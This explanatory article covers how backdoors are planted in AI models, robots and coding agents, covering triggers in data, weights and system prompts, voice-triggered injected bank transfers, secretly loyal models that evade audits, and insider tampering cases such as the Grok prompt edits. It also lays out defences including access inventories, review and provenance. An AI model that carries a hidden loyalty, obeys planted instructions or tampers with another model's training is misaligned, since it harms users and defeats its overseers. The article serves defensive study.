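# Backdoors and malicious code in AI systems and robots: how they are planted, found and contained

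## How a hidden command can be put into an AI system

A backdoor, or trojan, in an AI system is deliberately planted hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen signal appears. The signal is called the trigger, and it can be a word, an image, a date, a place or a whole situation. The system's response is called the payload. Without the trigger, the system does its job normally and passes ordinary tests, so its owner has no particular reason to look for a backdoor.

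A kitchen robot with a hidden command can carry out ordinary orders correctly, such as bringing coffee when someone asks for it. But when the order is "serve apple herical", the robot puts an apple on the cutting board, picks up a knife and moves to cut a hand. The nonsense word "herical" is the trigger, and the cut is the payload. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) ran this attack on a real robot arm, with a toy knife and a toy hand.

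### Readable code and unreadable weights

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that one person wrote and another can read. If the kitchen robot ran on such a program alone, the planted rule would be a line in a file, like "if the order contains this word, run that routine". Programmers call this kind of line a logic bomb. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a logic bomb as code that someone inserts intentionally and that "will set off a malicious function when specified conditions are met".

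Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Ohio, wrote a hidden command that would lock out every user if the company disabled Lu's own account. According to the US Department of Justice, Lu named the code "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", which is the company's list of accounts. Lu was sentenced to four years in prison. Any colleague who opened the file and understood the abbreviation could have seen both the condition and the damage it would trigger.

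A model has no such file. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training sets, and a large language model has billions of them. No single number stands for "herical". *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) illustrates how the weights can still hold a rule by picturing two networks side by side. One does the customer's job and the other detects the trigger, and a final layer picks the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. The attacker usually can't add a second network, because the customer has specified the design, so training has to find weights that make one network do both jobs.

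The weights can give some sign of a backdoor. In one of their own backdoored networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of artificial neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. But they found these groups by comparing pictures with and without the trigger, which a customer who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

### Four places to plant a command

An attacker can tamper with the data that trains an AI model, the model's weights, the standing instructions it receives with every request, or the software around it. Different people have access to each of these.

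The software includes the training code, the libraries it calls, the program that loads the model and the program that turns the model's output into actions. An organisation's own programmers can change most of this, and so can the maintainers of outside libraries. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST catalogue of attacks on AI systems, treats control of the source code as a separate attacker capability and mentions third-party libraries and even the random number generator as targets. An attacker with this access can write a logic bomb that leaves the model unchanged, or alter the training code so that it produces a backdoored model.

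More outsiders can reach an AI system's training data than any other part of it. Developers collect text and images from all over the web, and some datasets are just lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and put new content there. Later stages of training can draw on large numbers of human contributors, any of whom might be hostile. Data poisoning means planting examples in this material so that the model learns behaviour the attacker has chosen. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) demonstrates it on smolVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. After training on a few doctored demonstrations, the model moved the robot's joints to one fixed position whenever an instruction began with "!Imperio", regardless of the camera images.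 Instructions without the word worked as before.

Anyone who trains, stores or distributes a model can tamper with its weights. This includes the developer's engineers, contractors who do the fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples) and anyone who uploads a checkpoint, a saved file of weights, for others to download. It also includes the makers of adapters, small add-on files of weights that change how a larger model behaves. Gu and colleagues also allow for an attacker who sets some weights by hand instead of through training. Data poisoning changes the weights too, but the bad examples may remain in the dataset, where someone could find them. A supplier who tampers with a checkpoint can provide a clean dataset with it.

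Finally, a hidden command can be put in an AI system's standing instructions. The main one is the system prompt, text that an application's designer puts in front of every request. Whoever runs the application can change it, and so can anyone able to edit the file or files it comes from. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding tool Codex assembles its instructions from OpenAI's server, a configuration file on the user's machine, and other sources that the tool gathers by itself.

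An attacker can put a backdoor in a system prompt without training the model. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), the attacker adds a "Special Instruction" to a robot's system prompt: if the robot has turned clockwise, then moved sideways to the right, then to the left, its next command must be to stop. The model itself is unaltered and follows the rules it received. The system prompt is also the only place where a language model's backdoor is legible, because the rule is a plain sentence, though someone still has to open the prompt and read it.

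### From planted words to a deed

A language model produces text, and text by itself moves no motor and no money. It becomes action when the model is part of an agent, a model connected to tools so that software carries out its output. Bolin sets out the cycle, usually called the agent loop, in roughly these steps:

1. The software builds a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request.
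2. The software sends the prompt to the model, and the model writes a response.
3. The software looks at what came back. If it is a final answer, the user gets it and the loop ends. If it is a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs, the loop goes on.
4. The software runs the tool. It might execute a command, edit a file or query a database.
5. The software adds the result to the end of the prompt and goes back to step 2.

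A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls this way, and the user may see little besides the final message. At step 3, a simple system checks that the tool call has the right format, but not that it matches what the user asked for. If a planted phrase makes the model write a harmful call in the right format, the call will therefore go through to step 4.

Whether a backdoor in a language model can control a robot depends heavily on the format of the output it corrupts. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) tested backdoored adapters on a small wheeled robot whose software converted a short structured record from the model (a forward speed, a turning speed and a duration) into motor commands. In some adapters, the trigger made the model write the wrong instruction in plain English, such as "Turn left", which did not reliably change how the robot moved. In others,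 it made the model write the wrong structured record, which the robot carried out. Models with the second kind of backdoor delivered the malicious command in 83% of triggered trials on average and still handled more than 93% of clean orders correctly. The trigger was the phrase "robot car", so "Move the car forward" produced a command to drive forward, but "Move the robot car forward" produced a command to turn.

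A backdoor in one component can cause a different component to carry out a hidden command. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in speech-recognition models that transcribe spoken requests for an agent. The trigger was one particular person's natural voice. When that person spoke, the model transcribed the words and added a line asking for a $5,000 bank transfer. The agents that received the transcripts, running on GPT-4o and several Claude models, had no backdoor of their own. In a sealed-off test environment, they made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases, the rate for the most susceptible combination. They received the extra line as part of the user's message. A log of transcripts would show the added request but not what triggered it, because a transcript doesn't record whose voice it was.

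### Failures that resemble backdoors

Some other failures look much the same from outside, and a defender who mixes them up will search in the wrong place.

Prompt injection is the attack most closely related to a backdoor. An attacker gets instructions into material that the system adds to its trusted prompt, such as a web page that an agent reads or a message that a user types. The attack happens while the system is in use, and an attack placed in a web page stops if the page is removed. A jailbreak is a request worded to get around the restrictions on a model's output. Neither attack requires earlier tampering, so the model can be exactly the one its developer meant to release.

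Backdoors, prompt injections and jailbreaks can overlap. A malicious line in a system prompt works the same way as a prompt injection, but it counts as a backdoor because it is in the trusted text, stays there between sessions and takes effect only when triggered. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoned training that makes one phrase work as a universal jailbreak, which is a backdoor whose payload is a jailbreak. In the bank-transfer case, the backdoor's payload is a prompt injection.

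Models also misread images and misunderstand instructions without any interference, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their catalogue because no attacker is involved. Adversarial examples fall between these mistakes and backdoors, because an attacker causes the error but does so by altering the input, not the model. Gu and colleagues compare them to bugs in an uncorrupted model. To fool an uncorrupted sign detector, an attacker has to search for a pattern of stickers that happens to work, whereas someone planting a backdoor chooses the sticker first and trains the model to respond to it. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples are solved, because neural networks are meant to pick out features of an input and treat them specially.

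Finally, a model might develop a harmful goal during training that nobody has tampered with. It might act on that goal only in certain situations, which would look much like a backdoor trigger. Because nobody chose a signal or altered a file, checking suppliers and access records would turn up nothing, but tests of the model's behaviour could still catch the problem.

### How well a backdoor works, and how little it shows

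Two measures describe a backdoor. The first is the attack success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the payload appears. The second is how little the tampering shows when the trigger is absent, which researchers usually judge by comparing accuracy on clean inputs with that of an honest model. Here are some invented counts for the kitchen robot:

| Test | Orders | Correct | Payload | Other error |
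|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model, clean orders | 1,000 | 962 | 0 | 38 |
| Backdoored model, clean orders | 1,000 | 958 | 1 | 41 |
| Backdoored model, orders with trigger | 100 | 3 | 96 | 1 |

The attack success rate is 96 out of 100, or 96%. Accuracy on clean orders falls from 96.2% to 95.8%, a drop too small to reveal the backdoor, because chance alone typically moves a score like this by about 0.6 of a percentage point when there are 1,000 orders. A buyer who ran only the clean tests would accept the backdoored model, even after running twice as many of them.

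The single payload in the second row, where the backdoor went off by accident, is a better clue. Al Nahian and colleagues measure such accidents with a "false trigger rate", the chance that a word outside the trigger set activates the attack. Attackers want this rate to be low, and they can achieve that. In one speech model, the voice backdoor of Krčo and colleagues succeeded on 90.2% of the target's recordings and misfired on 1.7% of other people's. In another model, it succeeded on 97.0% and misfired on 0%.

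A modest attack success rate isn't very reassuring, because an attacker who wants one fraudulent bank transfer needs the payload to appear only once. Krčo and colleagues also note that a backdoor that activates less often may be harder to notice.

### BadNets and what followed

Researchers had hidden a trojan in a neural network by 2013, but the modern line of work starts with BadNets. Gu and colleagues at New York University were worried about the practice, increasingly common in 2017, of paying someone else to train a model or downloading one already trained. In their scenario, the customer holds back some test images and accepts the model only if it scores well on them. The attacker must supply a model that passes this test but contains a backdoor.

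The main experiment used a detector that sorted US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, with a dataset of 8,612 images. The researchers made three backdoored versions that would report a stop sign as a speed limit when a trigger appeared on it. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. On clean images, the backdoored detectors had average accuracies of 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, close enough to the original detector's 90.0% to pass a test on such images. With the trigger present, they misclassified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs as speed limits. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the backdoored detector labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. This real-world test used a single photograph and did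 not involve a moving car.

The averages make the attack look somewhat harder to detect than it was. In the bomb version, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a customer who scored each type of sign separately would have noticed.

The backdoor survived when the model was adapted to a new task. When the researchers retrained a backdoored US sign detector on clean Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than the 72.7% of an equivalent detector without a backdoor. When the trigger was present, its score fell to 61.6%. The retraining had replaced only the final layers, as was common practice, and kept the earlier layers, which contained the neurons that responded to the trigger.

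The trigger has changed more than any other part of a backdoor attack since 2017. The BadNets attacker has to put a sticker on a sign, and as late as 2025 Vassilev and colleagues described backdoor attacks as needing control of both the training data and the finished model's inputs. The voice backdoor does not require control of those inputs, because the victim sets it off by talking and the attacker does nothing after the tampering. In *Silent Sabotage*, the robot's own movements set off the backdoor, and Xie and Wei-Kocsis used a phrase that anyone operating a robot car might say. A filter that screens inputs for strange words or odd patches would have nothing to remove in these last three cases.

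## Listing who can change the system, and what past tampering shows

Somebody has to plant every backdoor, so a defender can work out in advance who could do it, even when a filter can't recognise the trigger. The defence is an inventory of access, and a spreadsheet is enough for this. The inventory is meant to guard against changes by someone whose access nobody had thought about, such as an intern who can edit shared training code, or a stranger who has obtained a token (a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password).

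### Drawing up the inventory

Each row of the inventory is one component that affects what the system does, such as a dataset, checkpoint, system prompt or release script. The other columns record who can write to the component, who would notice a change, and what the system could do as a result.

The "who can write" column should list what each account can do, not what people's jobs are supposed to involve. Job titles leave out the automated accounts that build and release software, and they are misleading about senior leaders. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that these leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Junior engineers work directly on the training pipeline and attract less attention than executives. AI agents need entries too, because AI companies already use models to write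 code, and Banerjee and Aarne argue that a model with harmful goals of its own could tamper with the training of its successor.

The "who would notice" column needs a named person or an automatic check, plus a guess at how long noticing would take. Logs don't count if nobody reads them. If someone damages a model's weights crudely, by setting some to zero or adding random noise, Banerjee and Aarne expect the developer to catch it easily, because developers record the model's error at each checkpoint and the error would jump. They worry more about a model swap, in which the attacker replaces the real model with a poisoned version trained elsewhere. The poisoned model may score just as well as the original, so the check has to be on the file itself. This is usually done with a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents do.

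The last column records the worst thing the system's permissions allow, whatever its owner uses it for. An agent that can delete cloud servers needs more protection than a model that drafts text for a person to read, even if both run on the same weights.

### A coding agent, worked through

Suppose a company of thirty people downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on its own past code changes and runs it as a coding agent. The agent can read the company's repositories, run tests, propose changes and log in to the test servers. A first draft of the inventory might look like this:

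| Component | Who can write to it | Who would notice a change | What an altered version could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | Its developer; whoever controls the developer's upload account; two of the company's three machine-learning engineers | Nobody | Write insecure code when a trigger appears |
| Fine-tuning examples | All twelve programmers, through the code they commit; a contractor who cleans the data | The contractor, if the bad examples look odd | Teach the model a backdoor |
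| Training code and libraries | The three machine-learning engineers; outside maintainers | Colleagues, for the company's own code; nobody, for library updates | Ruin training runs or plant a backdoor |
| Checkpoint store | The three machine-learning engineers; the training server's account | Nobody | Replace the whole model |
| System prompt | Four engineers; the support manager, through an admin page | Users, if the agent behaves strangely | Redirect every session at once |
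| Agent program and its extensions | The vendor; anyone holding the vendor's publishing token | The vendor or outside researchers | Run commands on every programmer's machine |
| Files in the repositories | Every programmer; outsiders, where the company copies in open-source code | Whoever reviews that change | Feed the agent instructions |
| Permissions and logs | Two administrators | Each other | Open up any other row and erase the traces |

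The checkpoint store should probably come first, because any one of three people can replace the whole model there without anyone noticing, and the same three also control the training code. A list of checksums that these engineers can't edit would help, as would requiring a second person to approve each replacement. But a checksum only shows that a file hasn't changed since the checksum was recorded, so it will still match if the model already had a backdoor when the company downloaded it. That is a real possibility, since researchers have found malicious model files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

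Banerjee and Aarne think AI companies probably vet fine-tuning examples less strictly than text from the web, because the companies expect outsiders to poison the web and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. In the invented company, every programmer contributes to the training set by doing their normal work.

Repository files, which have their own row in the table, can do more than mislead a model. *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a flaw in software behind the company's coding assistant. If a programmer opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. Anyone able to write to those files could therefore run commands on the programmer's machine.

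If something goes wrong, the company can use the same table to see which accounts to check and to start working out whom it has to notify.

### Tokens that nobody was watching

The assistant in that bulletin, Amazon Q Developer, had already been attacked in July 2025, when an outsider got malicious code into its extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. The attacker intended the planted commands to delete users' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025).

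AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an outsider used a GitHub token to add code to the extension's public repository. The token was held by an automated build service and had wider permissions than it should have had. The release process automatically included the attacker's code in version 1.84.0. That version had already gone out when the attacker's own syntax error stopped the code from running, and AWS reported no changes to customers' systems.

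Amazon doesn't seem to have found the change itself, since its AWS bulletin of 23 July credited security researchers with reporting it. The attacker also contacted the news site 404 Media, wanting to expose Amazon's "AI security theater", a phrase quoted by the security news service BeyondMachines. AWS first said only that a "potentially unapproved code modification was attempted", but two days later it acknowledged in a revised bulletin that the malicious code had reached users. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. The token would have been missing from any inventory that listed only the people able to change the system.

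Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes a similar attack on another coding agent. On 17 February 2026, someone used a compromised token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public registry of software packages. The only change was an extra installation step that put OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the user's machine. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline took about eight hours to publish a corrected version and revoke the token. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Cline also switched to publishing through OpenID Connect, which can give each release a short-lived credential so that there is no permanent token to steal.

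The release delivered no malicious code, as Cline stresses, but the attacker chose what went into the installation step and could have chosen something much worse.

### People who already had access

Davis Lu, the developer whose hidden code locked out a whole company, was an employee and didn't need to steal anything to plant it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, Lu had worked there since 2007 and began the sabotage after a 2018 reorganisation reduced Lu's responsibilities and system access. By 4 August 2019, Lu had introduced code that crashed servers and stopped people from logging in. Lu also wrote code to delete colleagues' profiles. The lockout was triggered on 9 September, when the company fired Lu and disabled the account. It affected thousands of users around the world, and the company lost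 hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Lu's employer had already cut Lu's access once, but Lu could still plant the malicious code. The code had been causing trouble for about five weeks before the company closed Lu's account. The crashes made the damage obvious, and investigators later found that Lu had searched for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly. The Department of Justice's description of the case doesn't mention any changes the company made afterwards. An inventory of who could change the system would have been most useful in 2018, when someone could have checked what Lu could still write to.

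ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accuses a former intern, a doctoral student surnamed Tian, of sabotaging AI training. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleges that Tian tampered with a research team's code in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how the team allocated its resources. The team's training tasks suffered and computing resources went to waste. ByteDance said the tampering did not affect its official projects and denied rumours of losses in the millions of dollars, as Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* noted. It still sued Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), and Wang and Jin reported that a Beijing court had accepted the case.

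Nearly all of this is ByteDance's side of the story. Tian did not immediately answer reporters' emails, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024), and there seems to be no public account of how the company traced the trouble to Tian. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August and, as Marketing-Interactive reported, sent all staff a notice describing the incident. These disciplinary measures don't change who can edit training code. ByteDance alleges damage to training, which is different from building a model that works for the attacker.

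In newer cases, the attack often comes right after a firing. US prosecutors say, in a statement quoted by Fixed Intel, that two brothers began deleting databases immediately after their employer, a contractor serving more than 45 federal agencies, fired them in a remote meeting in February 2025. In May 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) announced a prison sentence for a former contractor named Schultz, who attacked a company's network after losing the job and caused more than $862,000 in losses. Neither attack targeted an AI system, but both are good reasons to use the inventory to close every listed account and revoke every listed token before a dismissal meeting starts.

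In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, the most recent accusation against an insider at an AI company. Tucker (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that OpenAI said it had no indication the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. The room had no security camera when the device was placed there. Inventories of software access rarely include rooms, but anyone who can plug a device into a machine may be able to change what is on it.

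### The changes to Grok's system prompt

At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then kept talking about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the edit unauthorised and said it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

xAI did have a review process, but the person who made the edit got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Publication adds a lot of people to the "who would notice" column, provided that the published prompt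 is the one actually running.

This was the second such edit in three months. In February 2025, Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* reports that an xAI engineering lead blamed a rogue employee and that the company reversed the change after users pointed it out. Any safeguards xAI added after February did not prevent the May edit.

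Users caught both changes because the effects showed up in ordinary conversations. An instruction that applied only to questions about one election in one country could have lasted much longer. The other cases came to light because servers crashed, training tasks failed, or the attacker told a journalist. Cases discovered in these ways are a poor guide to how much tampering goes unnoticed.

In one recorded case from 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted a backdoor in R1, a widely used model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pliny put text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train the model, and the text later let users bypass the model's restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne cite this as evidence that such attacks already happen outside the laboratory. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so it deserves some caution.

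### Secret loyalty

Some researchers fear secret loyalties more than any other kind of quiet tampering. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term for a model that someone has intentionally caused to advance a particular actor's interests, without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The actor, called the principal, might be a government, a company or a single executive. The definition depends only on what the model does, who arranged it and who knows, so it applies even if a language model can't be loyal in the way a person can.

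Secret loyalties vary in how often they become active and how much freedom the model then has. At one extreme is an ordinary backdoor, with a fixed trigger and a fixed payload. At the other, a model would look for opportunities in every conversation and choose its own way of helping whoever it is loyal to, so a defender would have no particular trigger to find.

Tom Davidson and co-authors argue that AI systems secretly loyal to the leaders of institutions could help a small group seize power. Someone attempting a coup has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or warn others. If AI systems do much of that work, a leader with secretly loyal systems has fewer people to persuade. The leaders of AI companies would be especially well placed to create such loyalties, because they can reach the training process and overrule the people guarding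 it.

The danger would grow if models built other models. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Davidson argues that these attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A secretly loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors, so the attacker would only have to tamper once.

There are several objections. Banerjee and Aarne take the threat seriously, but judged in 2026 that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on an attacker's behalf. Later training might remove a loyalty planted months before release, although hidden behaviours have survived safety training in experiments. An attacker would also struggle to infiltrate every AI company, so a government could buy models from several and have them check one another's work. This would help much less if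 one company were far ahead of the rest.

A more hopeful argument is that the list of plausible principals is short. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls this a "tractable defensive foothold", since auditors can test a model for favouritism towards particular people. So far the experimental evidence for this is weak. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician. The models were meant to encourage users with extreme views to act on them when doing so would benefit the politician, and otherwise to behave like normal assistants.

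The trained models gave the loyal response in about 70% of the conversations meant to produce it. In similar conversations about other politicians, they gave it at most 1% of the time. Auditors who questioned the models with prepared prompts detected nothing when they did not know the politician's name. When they knew the name, their best method worked in 5 of 30 attempts on one model, and most methods did worse or failed completely.

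Lamerton and Roger also found that a version trained only on examples of the desired behaviour began to favour other politicians, mostly ones from the same political camp. It responded loyally in 19% of the tests with the wrong politician. An attacker who made that mistake would be easier to catch. Adding examples in which the model refused to help the wrong person fixed the problem. The largest model had only 32 billion weights, and it only encouraged people in conversation. It did not plan, use tools or influence another model's training, which the argument about seizing power requires.

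No one is publicly known to have deliberately trained a secret loyalty into a deployed model. The usual example is Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it doesn't meet the definition of a secret loyalty, which requires intent. The February 2025 edit to Grok's system prompt arguably comes closer, because someone deliberately instructed a deployed chatbot to shield two named people and didn't tell its users. But because the instruction was only in the system prompt, xAI could remove it without retraining the model.

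## Keeping one person from altering the system alone

Davis Lu sabotaged his employer's systems alone, and one person got around xAI's review process. Vetting staff more carefully helps only a little, because a background check can't predict a grudge that starts years after hiring or stop an outsider who steals an honest engineer's password. Companies therefore also try to organise the work so that nobody can change the system without someone else's agreement.

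### Five controls, in order of adoption

The simplest control is to reduce the number of people and accounts that can write to each component. In the thirty-person company with the coding agent, the support manager could suggest changes to the system prompt but not publish them. The training server's account needs to add new checkpoints but not overwrite old ones. Permissions should also expire. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, recommends that companies worried about insiders give nobody permanent access to the weights. It suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 copy them.

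RAND recommends that at least two people approve any update to sensitive code, and warns about ways around the rule, such as a "force submit" button or a route to the files that skips the normal tools. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for companies that expect attacks from the most capable states, suggests enforcing the rule with cryptography, for instance by splitting a secret between two people so that neither can act alone. It also repeats NIST's advice to rotate the pairs, which makes collusion harder.

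A contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, used legitimate access to its code to redirect other people's money. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for preventing software tampering, lists this as a change that a second reviewer could have caught. However, when researchers tried to slip deliberate flaws into Linux, a widely used operating system, reviewers caught most of them but not all.

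The third measure is to sign code changes. The programmer's computer uses a private key to compute a signature for each change, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone edits the change afterwards, the check fails. A signature identifies only the key, so someone who steals the key can sign in the victim's name. A valid signature also doesn't show whether the change is a good one. Signing is much more useful when machines are set up to run only signed code. Thiergart and colleagues require this on every machine with direct access to the most sensitive weights, and ban engineers from typing and running code interactively on those machines.

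The fourth control is a log that the people whose actions it records can't edit. RAND asks for this fairly early, and for better-defended companies it adds a one-way hardware link that sends the log to a separate network. In the thirty-person company, two administrators control both the permissions and the logs, so a copy should go to an account neither can open. Somebody also has to read the log, and Banerjee suspects that AI developers in a hurry skip checks even when they already have the data for them.

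Finally, when someone leaves, the company has to remove their access, including any tokens and automated accounts they set up. This doesn't remove code they have already planted, and in Lu's case disabling the account triggered it. A colleague should look through the leaver's recent changes and scheduled jobs before the company closes a privileged account. If a firing is sudden, there may be no time for that, and the company will have to cut access first and search immediately afterwards.

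### Following one malicious change

Suppose one of the company's three machine-learning engineers wants to put a backdoor in the coding agent. The engineer could add a line to the training script that loads an extra file of examples, and describe the change as a fix for slow loading. The engineer could also avoid review by editing the script directly on the training server, or by training a model elsewhere and replacing the company's checkpoint with it.

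| Control | Script change sent for review | Script edited on the server | Checkpoint replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow write access | No effect, because the engineer's job includes editing the script | Stops it, if only the release system can write to the server | Stops it, if only the training system can write to the store |
| Second approval | Stops it, if the reviewer questions the extra file | No effect | Stops it, if the store enforces approval |
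| Signed code changes | Records whose key signed it | Stops it, if the server refuses unsigned code | No effect |
| Log the engineer can't edit | Records it | Records it | Records it |
| Removal of access on leaving | Too late | Too late | Too late |

Automatic checks can stop both attempts to avoid review. If the engineer follows the rules, the reviewer has to catch the change by asking why a fix for slow loading needs a new data file and by opening that file. The script should also identify the file by checksum. Otherwise, the engineer can get a harmless file approved and change its contents the next day.

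The log doesn't by itself stop anyone from altering the script. But if a user noticed the agent behaving oddly six months later, the company could use the log to find out which training runs had used the altered version.

### Build records and training runs

Provenance, the verifiable record of where a file came from, connects the code a reviewer approved to the program users receive. SLSA's *Build* page defines three levels of provenance, plus a level zero with no requirements.

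Level 1 requires a record of who built a package, how, and from what. The record helps catch honest mistakes, but SLSA calls it "trivial to bypass or forge". At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so anyone who checks the signature can detect tampering after the build. According to SLSA, this should deter employees who are afraid of being fired. Level 3 also protects the build while it runs, by preventing one build from influencing another and keeping the steps a programmer writes from reaching the key that signs the record.

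SLSA's levels are for software packages, but the same ideas work for a training run if the checkpoint is treated as the package. The record then has to cover the starting model, the script, every data file, the library versions and the settings. The Level 3 rule about the signing key matters especially here because a programmer writes the training script, and an altered script that could reach the key could sign a false account of its own run.

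A Level 3 record would expose the engineer who edited the script on the server, because it would list a script that nobody had approved. The replaced checkpoint would have no valid record, so anyone who checked for one before putting the model into use would detect the replacement. Banerjee recommends repeating the checksum comparison regularly once the model is in use.

But if the reviewer had approved the extra data file, the record would be complete and accurate, and the model would still have a backdoor. The conference slides *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* list "malicious but properly-built source code" among the problems that SLSA doesn't solve on its own. SLSA also rates a package separately from the components it depends on, so a company could keep a complete and accurate record of its own fine-tuning and still inherit a backdoor from the model it downloaded.

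### Checking a training run afterwards

People can sometimes check ordinary software by building it again from the same source code and comparing the result with the original bit by bit. This rarely works for a large training run, even when nobody has tampered with it.

Two training runs can produce different weights, and therefore different checksums, even if nobody has tampered with either, because computers round their results. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Training splits huge sums across many processors, and the order in which their results are combined can vary from run to run. Each step builds on the weights from the previous one, so tiny differences grow. Developers can force a fixed order of calculation, but this usually slows training and may only work on the same hardware with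 the same software versions. Repeating the whole run would also roughly double the computing bill.

Repeating only parts of the training run takes less computation. The developer saves checkpoints during training and lists the examples used between each checkpoint and the next. An auditor picks a few of these stretches at random, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and checks whether the result is close enough to the next saved checkpoint. If the auditor repeats 10 of 200 stretches, the chance of picking at least one altered stretch is 5% if the attacker altered only one, and about 90% if the attacker altered 40. The auditor should always include the last stretch, because a model trained elsewhere and swapped in at the end wouldn't follow from the checkpoint before it.

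An attacker could still make some small changes that pass as "close enough". A bigger limitation is that the auditor repeats the training with the recorded script and data, so if these contain the engineer's extra file, the repetition will reproduce the backdoor. The audit can give good evidence that certain inputs produced certain weights, but somebody still has to examine the inputs.

Banerjee proposes a check that might help. If the company can prove that nobody has altered its stored training data, it could run the whole dataset through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. Any trigger in the data would set off its backdoor, exposing them both. This would take a lot of computing power, and the company might need to know roughly what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Banerjee thinks the second problem could be manageable, because only a few kinds of backdoor are truly dangerous.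 Proving that the data is unaltered may be harder.

### RAND's security levels, and what they leave out

AI companies and policymakers often describe security using five levels that RAND developed after interviewing 32 experts. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that limit a lone insider |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A record of which accounts accessed the weights |
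| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Logs that nobody can edit; physical security keys for logging in |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two approvals for sensitive code; no permanent access; repeated staff screening |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | At least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that handles the weights |
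| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network; supervised physical access for everyone |

A company at SL2 may have good security against outsiders and still be exposed to someone like Lu. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the highest level.

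RAND's five levels cover only the stealing, copying or imitating of weights, and deliberately leave out the protection of models from alteration. Banerjee argues that this leaves a serious gap, because a company could keep its weights perfectly secret while someone tampers with the model or its training data. Some of RAND's strongest measures do very little about tampering. For example, limiting how much data can leave the building makes it hard to steal a file of several terabytes, but an attacker who plants a backdoor doesn't need to take anything out and may only need to get a few bad examples into the training data.

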